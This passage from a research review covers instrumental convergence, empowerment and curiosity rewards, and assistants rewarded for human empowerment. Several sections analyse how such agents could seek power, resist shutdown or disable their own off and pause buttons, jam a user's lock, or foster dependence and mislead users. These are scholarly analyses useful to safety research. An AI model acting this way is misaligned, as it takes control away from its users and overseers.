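*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a modest version of instrumental convergence without assuming that goals take the form of rewards for states. It defines an agent as more powerful if the agent can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the possible outcomes. Tarsney shows that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer one situation to another if the first offers every option the second does and at least one more. If the first situation extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to prefer it and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, since a surviving agent can usually bring about whatever would have followed its death by doing nothing.

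In real choices, each option usually closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict, for every pair of options, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Which option gives the agent more power depends on what it wants. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome succeeds 100% of the time with the first option and 92% with the second. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes succeeds 11% of the time with the first and 25% with the second.

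An agent that could get nearly absolute power is easier to predict, since being able to bring about almost any outcome would help with almost any goal. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents do in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power has serious drawbacks. An agent can also have power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza are each so meek that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has complete power over the choice of pizza. But when agents have conflicting goals and won't defer to one another, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it.

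*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare. Likewise, a preference for keeping options open may be too weak to justify causing a catastrophe.

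Thorstad also objects to the method of counting goals. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it might count a different number of sheep, for example. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favor going there. Either engineers can easily remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and count them as one. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Similarly, someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of the crimes, but that doesn't mean they helped by luck.

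These are good objections to predicting what an agent will do from a count of possible goals. They are less effective against Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which depends on a particular goal that the robot could not achieve if it were switched off. Dreamland is a thought experiment, but agents with bonuses can have real ones, such as the noisy television for an agent that seeks prediction errors, or a remote control with a thousand working buttons for an agent that seeks empowerment. Such agents may ignore the rest of the world because a harmless substitute gives them as much reward, but a designer who relied on this to make an agent safe would also make it useless.

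### When the reward is control

On the basic route, the agent is rewarded for control itself. It has no further goal that could be satisfied, and there is no set point at which the reward for more control drops to zero. But the empowerment it can get is usually limited. Over n steps, it can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of actions, however much the agent owns. An agent with five actions that looks one step ahead already has the maximum of 2.32 bits in an open square of a grid, so taking over the rest of the building would add nothing.

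The logarithm also discourages large gambles. Suppose an agent can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes, which is 10 bits. A gamble that leaves it with only one outcome half the time is worthwhile only if it offers more than a million outcomes the other half. If the chance of failure is only one in ten, about 2,200 outcomes are enough. The agent would turn down most risky bids for power, but it would keep taking safe opportunities to increase its control.

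Short-sighted empowerment may still give an agent a reason to resist being switched off. The formula's horizon determines which outcomes count towards control, and the discount factor determines how much the agent cares about future control. At 2.32 bits a step and a discount factor of 0.99, staying on forever is worth about 232 bits, while being off is worth nothing. An agent that could foresee shutdown would therefore have a strong reason to avoid it. An agent that moves to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment would not notice shutdown until it came within the short horizon. A policy trained where nobody ever switches the agent off would have had no chance to learn about shutdown.

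Whether the agent seeks resources depends on which outcomes the designer counts. Ji and colleagues' agents gathered materials in Crafter because inventory was one of the outcomes counted. If other agents' behavior counts too, controlling them also becomes rewarding. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes a related reward that Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2019. Agents earn it for their causal effect on what other agents do, whether or not anyone benefits. This is closer to a reward for power over others than standard empowerment is, although an agent can earn it by persuading others as well as by obstructing them.

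### Several agents seeking control at once

An agent can end up restraining others even if its reward concerns only itself. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* studies this in two simulations. In the first, two agents each swing a pendulum with a motor, and an elastic cord connects the pendulums' tips. Each agent tries to maximize its influence over the angle of its own pendulum 1.3 seconds later, and treats the other agent's actions as noise.

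When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually swung upright and stayed there, while the cord held the weaker one down. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. A strong agent therefore did better by dominating than by cooperating. It got no reward for holding its neighbour down. If it wanted anything, it wanted control of its own pendulum, and the other agent's loss was a side effect.

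The second simulation used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. With only this tendency, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent's influence over its own heading fell. When the agents also steered to maximize that influence, they formed two streams flowing in opposite directions. In an earlier simulation by Henry Charlesworth and a colleague, agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible, and the flock stayed together and moved in one direction. Both simulations rewarded agents for keeping options open, but the social effects were almost opposite because the rewards counted different things as options.

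Researchers have observed simulated empowerment-seeking agents collecting materials, building shelters against enemies and, in the pendulum simulation, dominating a weaker neighbour. None of these simulations included an off switch or a person trying to use one. The claim that such agents would resist shutdown is an inference from the empowerment formula, and it assumes that the agent can foresee being switched off and has some way to prevent it.

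### An agent that wants only knowledge

Curiosity could lead an agent to seek power as a means to learning, because it has to survive to learn and may need telescopes or laboratories to answer some questions. Knowledge also increases power. Turner and colleagues describe an agent in a world with five possible final states, and measure its power by the average reward it can expect. Before it knows anything, it acts at random and its power is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the states, and to 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

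*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) modified AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. The new agent receives no reward from a teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world as fully as possible. This first version worked only in worlds without randomness. Laurent Orseau told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that it could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this by having the agent maximize its expected information gain. The corrected agent also avoids actions that would trap it permanently.

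In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave several ideal agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent change what it observes. An ordinary reinforcement learner can set the box to show it the highest possible reward. After that, its only remaining goal is to keep itself running, and Ring and Orseau find that under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because it can learn nothing from observations it has chosen itself.

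This is some of the best evidence that a reward can make an agent care about the world, not just its own observations. An agent with a bonus for prediction error might set the box to show static. But refusing the box doesn't make the knowledge seeker safer. It remains interested in the outside world, including anything there that could help it learn more, and its reward doesn't penalize harm it does along the way.

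The knowledge seeker's motive to survive should fade as it learns, however. If it begins with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its whole life. When only two equally likely hypotheses are left, it has already gained 9 of those bits and can expect at most 1 more by surviving. An empowerment seeker, by contrast, has as much to lose on its last day as on its first. The knowledge seeker is still dangerous because the last bit may take the most resources to obtain. If settling the final question requires a particle accelerator the size of a country, nothing in the agent's goal counts against building one.

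### Trying everything

Thorough exploration is risky even for an agent with no interest in power. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed, in any computable world, to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached. They prove that such an agent will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated, where "incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's world leads to almost perfect rewards forever.

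The main step is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has jumped off a wall ten times, been hurt each time, and decided never to do it again. In some conceivable world, everything so far would have happened the same way, but the eleventh jump would lead to perfect rewards forever. The agent has to do well in that world too, and it can't tell which world it is in, so it has to jump again. The same is true after any number of jumps. If each jump has a 1% chance of killing the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 jumps and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

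AIXI may leave a question unsettled because it decides that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing at first but may begin to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, so trying it again is worth at most 0.46. This is less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent stops trying it.

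The theorem is therefore about a demanding standard of learning, not about curiosity bonuses in general. But it holds for any event, not just the agent's destruction. An agent that meets this standard will eventually burn down the laboratory, for example, or lose the ability to. It could cause a disaster without wanting power or anything else the disaster would bring. Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Their agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more by watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help, though it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

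### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could make AI safe. In a television interview with Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". That year he founded the company xAI, whose stated aim is to understand the universe, and in a podcast interview in late 2025 he named curiosity, along with truth and beauty, as what matters most in AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the 2023 argument that scientists are interested in fruit flies too, and that this is usually bad for the flies.

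Musk's argument depends on what kind of curiosity the AI has. An agent that seeks prediction errors gets more reward from a screen of static than from any human being. An agent that seeks novelty might prefer a world war to another century of peace. The argument is most plausible for an agent that seeks information gain and plans ahead, because killing everyone would permanently destroy a source of information. Orseau and colleagues' agent avoids related irreversible mistakes.

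But an agent that could predict people well enough would have nothing more to learn from them, so curiosity would give it no reason to keep them. Long before that, it might learn faster by experimenting on a few thousand people than by leaving eight billion alone. Curiosity would protect humanity only if living, free people remained indefinitely more informative than anything else the agent could use the same space and energy for. Love differs from curiosity in this respect, since someone who loves her grandmother enjoys hearing a new story from her but still cares about her when the stories run out.

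## Rewarding an agent for human empowerment

A designer can use the empowerment formula to reward a machine for a person's control over the future instead of its own. The machine can then help without knowing what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to guess her goal might choose B and open only that door. A robot rewarded for her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the opening is too small for her, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

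### Clearing the way

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to whatever reward the machine already receives:

R = R_task + c·E(person)

Here R_task covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. They tested this in a small grid where a simulated person walks towards a goal and an assistant moves blocks out of her way. When four blocks boxed her in at the centre, she reached her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. With an assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates, one of them correct, she also always succeeded and needed only 2.6 steps. When any square could be the goal, that assistant succeeded half the time. Sometimes it moved a block onto the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal, so both stayed stuck.

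Calculating empowerment is too slow for a machine that has to learn alongside a person in real time, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute, the spread of final positions over ten random simulated runs. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also received the empowerment bonus, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft steady. But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

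### Control as people use it

Du and colleagues' measure covers everything a person could do, including much that nobody would want to do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure the influence of what the person actually does, which they call effective empowerment:

E = average of Σ γᵗ·I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)

where a_t is the person's action and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time. Their assistant learns to estimate this from experience. It trains networks to tell which later states go with which situations, once with the person's action as a clue and once without it. The difference between the two estimates gives the reward:

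log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

If a person goes left or right equally often and always ends up in the room she chose, learning which way she went doubles the probability of that room from 1/2 to 1, so the reward is 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues paired the assistant with a simulated cook in the game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least a constant times the square root of her effective empowerment. The proof assumes that no state is more likely to matter to her than any other.

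Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to a language model that suggests code. A programmer who is typing routine code has little effective empowerment, because anyone could predict what comes next. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop when the programmer faces a decision. To train it, the researchers cut finished programs at random points and ask a language model how likely the actual continuation was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation for which

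−log₂ P(continuation) < η

When η is 0.32, the continuation as a whole must be at least 80% likely. If the next three pieces of code are each 95% likely and the fourth is 50% likely, the assistant learns to write the first three and stop.

A language model playing the programmer solved difficult contest problems nearly three times as often with the new assistant as with a more conventionally trained one. Eighteen human programmers then compared the new assistant with an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Of the eighteen, 78% said they preferred the new one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% of the other's, and it interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333.

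These results show that people like an assistant that doesn't overreach, but are weaker evidence that the assistant gave them more control. The human study set η at 4, which allows continuations as unlikely as one in 16, so a suggestion could contain as much uncertainty as nearly four coin tosses. Predictability is also a poor guide to importance. A variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference, while a default setting that exposes users' passwords might be predictable because most programmers accept it. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate a rough approximation.

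### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace channel capacity with a count of the goals a person could attain. For each goal g that she might have, the assistant estimates the probability V(g) that she would attain it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for how the assistant itself will behave. Her power is

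W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

If a person can reach either of two rooms for certain, she has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two lotteries, each of which gives one of two prizes at random, she can reach each of four goals with probability 1/2, and she has 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more.

Because people make mistakes, having more options can leave a person with less power. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to press the button she intends as any particular wrong one. This formula gives her the most power with 19 buttons. She would then press the right one only 53% of the time, so maximizing her power still means accepting many errors in return for variety.

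To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use a total that, apart from an adjustment for changes over time, is

U = −Σ 2^(−W)

Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers this total by 1/2. Giving more power to someone who already has 1 bit raises it by less than 1/2, however much that person gains. The total therefore falls if the assistant takes away one person's last choice between two things to give more power to another person who already has at least 1 bit. In a small test, a robot with this objective fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

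*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a person has one of four goals and three turns to act. One assistant lets her flip any of seven useless switches but blocks all four goals. Counting doing nothing, she has eight choices per turn, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment over the three turns. Another assistant freezes the switches and unblocks the goals. She can then attain whichever goal she wants but has only 3.7 bits, so an assistant rewarded for her empowerment would act like the first.

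The paper also studies goal revelation, how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This has an apparent advantage as a reward, since it is 0 bits with the switches and 2 bits when the goals are open, but it doesn't measure whether the person gets what she wants. For example, a drinks machine might give a customer the tea or coffee she requests 90% of the time and otherwise give nothing. If an engineer swaps the wires and she keeps pressing the same buttons, she never gets the drink she wants, yet an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits about her goal, the same as before. Only the measure based on attaining goals distinguishes the original machine from the rewired one.

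These are constructed cases, and the measures agree more often in ordinary ones. The researchers generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 58% of them, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

### Two open doors

Suppose a woman stands between two open doors, and the only outcome that counts is which room she is in. She has 1 bit of control. If she walks into the left room and permanently locks the door, she has none, even if she has always wanted to live there.

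An assistant whose reward at each step is her empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.99, can expect a discounted total of 100 bits if the doors stay open. Once she locks herself in, it gets nothing. If it can foresee this, its best move is to jam the lock or hide the key. This doesn't lower her empowerment, because being locked in isn't one of the outcomes counted.

We could count being locked in as a third outcome. A working lock then gives her 1.58 bits at each step until she uses it, compared with 1 bit if the assistant jams it. By this calculation, the assistant should leave the lock alone only if she is almost certain not to use it (less than about a 0.6% chance at each step).

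The copilot that hovered instead of landing did something similar. Heitzig and Potham also expect their assistant to give people the means to harm themselves only if it thinks they are very unlikely to use them. Many people would welcome that caution, but the formula gives the assistant the same kind of reason to stop the woman from moving into her favourite room. Myers and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They note that a family with a child has fewer choices of holiday, and say they don't want assistants to prevent people from having children.

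Effective empowerment gives a better result in the two-door case. If the woman is equally likely to prefer either room, her first choice carries 1 bit. If she would then stay in that room whether or not the door was locked, her later actions carry no information about where she will be, so the assistant gains nothing by jamming the lock. But if she might sometimes go back, the assistant does gain something by jamming it.

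Heitzig and Potham's measure is another partial answer, because it takes the assistant's own behaviour into account. If the assistant would always stop the woman from locking the door, she cannot attain the goal of being locked in, so she has less power from the start. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their assistant to ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible request, but to obey in the end. In their example, the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and the assistant asks twice. That assistant gives no weight to the person's power at later times, and it would ask more often if it did.

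The assistant's off switch creates a similar conflict. Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to disable a button that would destroy it, unless people were very unlikely to press the button, because a destroyed assistant can't help anyone. If the assistant considered itself very helpful, it might also disable its pause button.

### Options worth having

Autonomy is, roughly, governing one's own life, and philosophers usually think it requires more than having many possible outcomes. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. He can decide only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Raz denies that the man is autonomous, because none of his options matters enough. Yet ten independent yes-or-no choices of this kind would give him 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for a graduate choosing between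 four careers.

The best reply is to weight each option by how likely people are to want it, so that scratching an ear counts for almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reject this weighting, although they connect their measure with Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. One of their axioms requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are. They want to avoid guessing what an individual wants, since people's goals change and are hard to infer. The agent's designer still has to decide which goals to include, and leaving one out gives it a weight of zero. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general.

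Weighting by likelihood also disadvantages people with unusual aims. Suppose that 99% of people in the woman's position want the left room and 1% want the right. If we weight the terms in the sum accordingly, closing the right door lowers her power by only about 0.014 bits. An assistant would therefore close it for a very small gain elsewhere, even though one person in a hundred wants only the room behind it. The assistant could change the weights when she shows an interest in the right room, but then it would be inferring her goals again, which Du and colleagues set out to avoid. They suggest that future assistants might combine the two methods.

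### Choices of one's own

Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug because he craves it but wishes the craving did not move him. His action determines what happens, yet in an important sense the choice isn't his own. A formula that uses only actions and outcomes gives him full credit for the choice, just as it does for someone who tosses a coin to choose between the doors.

Taking advice is a more everyday case. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. In Oberman's model, the person does what the adviser recommends a fraction ε of the time and otherwise follows her own plan. Her reliance changes from one round to the next:

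ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)·ε(t) + η·(1 − ε(t))

where δ is the rate at which reliance fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. The adviser is rewarded for the user's approval, which rises with her reliance.

In Oberman's numerical example, the user's reliance doesn't fade. A message that encourages dependence lowers the user's approval of the adviser by 0.1 now. If the user starts with no reliance, the message also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to her approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains outweigh this loss only if at least 15 rounds follow. The adviser's best policy is therefore never to encourage dependence in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions of 16. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive, and an enforced limit on ε protects the user's ability to carry out her own plans, but neither undoes the effects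 of advice she has already followed.

This adviser is rewarded for approval, not for the user's empowerment, so the model does not show that the proposal fails. But the usual formula for empowerment might not prevent the problem either, because the driver can still turn the wheel either way at every junction, which leaves her empowerment there unchanged. Oberman instead measures what a person could secure by her own plan, whatever the adviser said. This follows Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. An assistant rewarded for increasing this measure would have a reason to keep her reliance on it low.

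Oberman's model leaves out changes in what the person wants, which an adviser could also influence. Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant might mislead a person about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave that person less able to attain their goals.

### Tied to the mast

Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He gives up nearly all his control, yet this seems a good example of someone governing his own life. People who marry, take religious vows or hand their car keys to a friend before a party also limit what they can do later, often for good reasons.

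A defender of the proposal can reply that the measure should cover whole courses of events. The goal-revelation paper allows goals of this kind, such as never entering a certain room. Ulysses can then attain the goal of hearing the Sirens and surviving only if he has a rope, so the rope adds to his power. This works if the assistant measures his power once, before the voyage. If it measures again at sea, when he is tied up and can do almost nothing, it has a reason to untie him, and he is also telling it to. Counting his options doesn't settle whether his earlier or his later instruction carries more authority, so someone has to decide.

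### Help at someone else's expense

Empowering one person can reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They studied this in simulated grids containing a user, a bystander, and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference policy, such as moving boxes at random. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids.

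For the same layout, the rate depended strongly on what the assistant was trained to maximize, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. The simulated people followed fixed policies, whereas a real bystander might complain or move the boxes back. *Multi-Agent Empowerment* calls an agent altruistic if it maximizes another agent's empowerment. By that definition, Yang and colleagues' assistant is altruistic towards the user even when it reduces the bystander's empowerment. A total such as Heitzig and Potham's would at least include the bystander's loss, although maximizing it could still favour taking some control from one person to give more to another.

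### Autonomy or its measure

An assistant trained in one of these ways may not want people to be autonomous, even if it often helps them. If desire is located in the reward, the assistant wants whatever the formula measures, such as a wide spread of landing positions or a large number of attainable goals. It may instead want only things that have tended to raise the reward, such as boxes being out of the way, if desire is located in the learned value function. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to limit its own observations might learn to exploit its reward.

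Tests of behaviour that the formula doesn't mention would give better evidence. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a language model asks clarifying questions, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning, corrects misinformation, keeps appropriate social boundaries and avoids manipulating the user's values. They found low to moderate support for human agency in the assistants. Ellis and colleagues' assistant learned only to stop at unpredictable points in code. If similar training also made a general assistant better at leaving important decisions to users, that would suggest the assistant had learned something broader than where to stop.

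A harder test would make the score conflict with the person's considered wishes. Suppose the woman between the doors says that, after years of thought, she wants to lock the left one behind her. An assistant that cared about her autonomy would take this as evidence that its score was misleading in her case, much as de Font-Reaulx thinks people can disregard a misleading reward signal. An assistant that only maximized the score would treat it as a warning that she was about to lower the score by locking the door.

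## Exploration that is learned rather than built in

An agent can have a good reason to explore even if nobody gives it a bonus for exploring. Suppose a slot machine has two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 on every pull. The other arm pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. With ten pulls, an agent that always chooses the safe arm earns 5. An agent that tries the other arm first earns 10 if that arm pays. If it doesn't, the agent switches to the safe arm for the remaining nine pulls and earns 4.5. Trying the other arm first therefore earns 7.25 on average.

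Either arm gives 0.5 on average on the first pull, so the whole gain of 2.25 comes from using the result on the nine pulls that follow. With n pulls left, the gain is (n − 1)/4, which is zero for a single pull. If the safe arm gave 0.6 instead, trying the other arm first would raise the average total over ten pulls from 6 to 7.7, but trying it on the last pull would lose 0.1 on average.

### Training an agent to learn

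An agent that trains on a single machine learns only to prefer that machine's better arm. To learn a strategy that works on new machines, it has to train on many different ones, an approach known as meta-learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) did this with neural networks that have a memory. The network's weights, the strengths of its connections, change slowly through ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to raise the total reward over a whole run with each machine. Its activations, the temporary signals inside it, change with every pull because the network receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. The program clears the activations before each new machine but keeps the weights.

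Over thousands of two-armed machines, runs that try the unknown arm first and then act on the result earn more on average, so training makes this behavior more common. If an engineer then freezes the weights, the network still tries the unknown arm, and the payout changes its activations and therefore its next choice. It learns about each new machine without any change to its weights. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the inputs, their networks did no better than chance.

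In one of their experiments, an agent gives up immediate reward for information. It gets five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the rest give 1, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the best arm, so 0.2 means the second arm. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gives 0.55 on average and any other arm gives 1.4. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms one by one until the best turns up.

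### Exploring for the points

Exploration of this kind looks like a derived desire. The agent's training rewarded only the payouts, and pulling the eleventh arm helped only because it led to larger payouts. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, compare this kind of exploration to a child playing hide-and-seek who checks unfamiliar places to catch more friends. On Haziza's view, the child isn't curious about the places, since the child doesn't want to know about them for their own sake.

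A hand-coded bonus looks more like a basic desire. Suppose an experimenter makes two agents pull the safe arm, which gives 0.6 points per pull, nine times and then lets them choose freely on the tenth and last pull. An agent that explores only for later points has no reason to try the other arm. An agent with a count bonus and a β of 0.3 expects 0.69 from the safe arm and 0.8 from the other arm, with bonuses included. It chooses the other arm, giving up 0.1 points on average for information it can never use.

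The exploration is a derived desire, though, only if the agent connects the pull with the later points in some way, and a trained network might just have acquired a fixed routine. Wang and colleagues have some evidence on this from a task with two buttons and two rooms. Each button usually leads to its own room but a quarter of the time leads to the other, and one room gives a reward much more often than the other. Suppose the agent presses the left button, lands in the right-hand room by accident and receives a reward. An agent that repeats whatever preceded a reward will press left again, while one that takes account of how the buttons work will press right. The trained network followed the second pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other interpretations. If they are right that the network plans, however, it comes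 closer to having beliefs about means than a model-free agent with a bonus does.

### Shorter horizons and useless information

If an agent explores only as a means to something else, it should explore less when it has less time to use what it finds. Duan and colleagues trained agents for small random worlds with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes in a world, their agent earned an average total reward of 156, compared with 150 for a method that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. Over a hundred episodes, the bonus method was slightly ahead, 1,935 to 1,914. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, too many to estimate in ten episodes, and they think their agent did well in the short runs because it had learned to stop exploring sooner.

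Rentschler and Roberts directly varied how useful information was. They trained a language model to play a three-armed machine whose payouts changed at random intervals, and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best arm. The model scored 0.70 when the payouts lasted 30 episodes on average, 0.33 when they lasted three on average, and 0.04 when they changed after every episode. Its score also fell to about zero when its memory was too short to hold earlier results. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring conditions and memory. But they measured reward, and if the payouts change after every episode, an agent that explores often will score no better than one that doesn't explore. A more direct test would count how often the agent gives up a known reward to try an unknown arm.

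The two-armed machine could provide one. An experimenter could train an agent on runs of different lengths, show it how many pulls remain, and check whether it avoids the unknown arm on the last pull when the safe arm pays 0.6. The experimenter could also make the information useless by announcing that the unknown arm will lock after the first pull. Trying it would then lower the average total over ten pulls from 6 to 5.9.

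### Exploring anyway

An agent might fail these tests for several reasons. If it had trained only on ten-pull runs, it would rarely have faced an unexplored arm at the end, so it might treat the last pull like the first. It would then be mistaken about whether exploring helps, and a little more training should correct it. An agent might also fail because it forgets. Duan and colleagues' agent had two attempts at each maze and usually went straight to the target on the second. Occasionally it explored again, seemingly because it had forgotten where the target was, and exploring is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know.

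Some exploration has no purpose. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the model no credit for anything that happened after the present episode, so training gave it no incentive to gather information. On the three-armed machine, the model explored about as successfully as before. They attribute this to its estimates of uncertain payouts, which vary almost as if it were drawing them at random from the plausible values, and it pulls whichever arm looks best. On the two-armed machine, an agent like this would estimate the unknown arm at 1 about half the time and pull it, even with one pull left, without seeking information as a means or as an end. The effect was weaker in a maze with holes in the floor, where ignoring later episodes reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

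An agent that learned to seek information because doing so earned points might also have come to want information for its own sake. Similarly, a man who takes up running to lose weight may keep running after he has lost it, either because he has come to love it or out of habit. If the park where he runs closes, he will look for another route if he loves running, but may stay at home if he runs only out of habit. Likewise, an agent that has come to want information should find new ways to get it when the old one stops working, even if the information earns no points.

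The reward-based theory of desire seems to rule out a basic desire for information in an agent trained only on points, because only points produced a learning signal. But Wang and colleagues argue that the trained network runs a learning procedure of its own, which can be very different from the one that trained it. If that inner procedure treated information as a reward, the theory would imply that the agent had such a desire, even though its designers never rewarded information.

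Agents can also fail to learn to explore. Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, added a small penalty for exploratory actions to tasks that require memory. The penalty didn't change the best strategy, but agents settled into poor behaviour before they could discover it. Either of two exploration bonuses solved the problem. A designer may therefore need to reward exploration for its own sake at first, even if the agent is meant to end up valuing it only as a means.

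### Evolving a reward

The contrast between built-in and learned exploration is less clear when the bonus itself is the product of a search. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function as something evolution might select. An agent learns during its lifetime from a reward r, while an outer search judges the whole lifetime by a separate measure of fitness, F. The best reward function is

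r* = argmax over r of the average F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r)

One experiment tested 54,000 reward functions and measured an agent's fitness by the number of meals it ate. The agent lived in a grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version of the task, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized a hungry agent by 0.05 at most steps but by only 0.01 when a box was just opening. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and it had already learned the way to them when food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to open the boxes even more often, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

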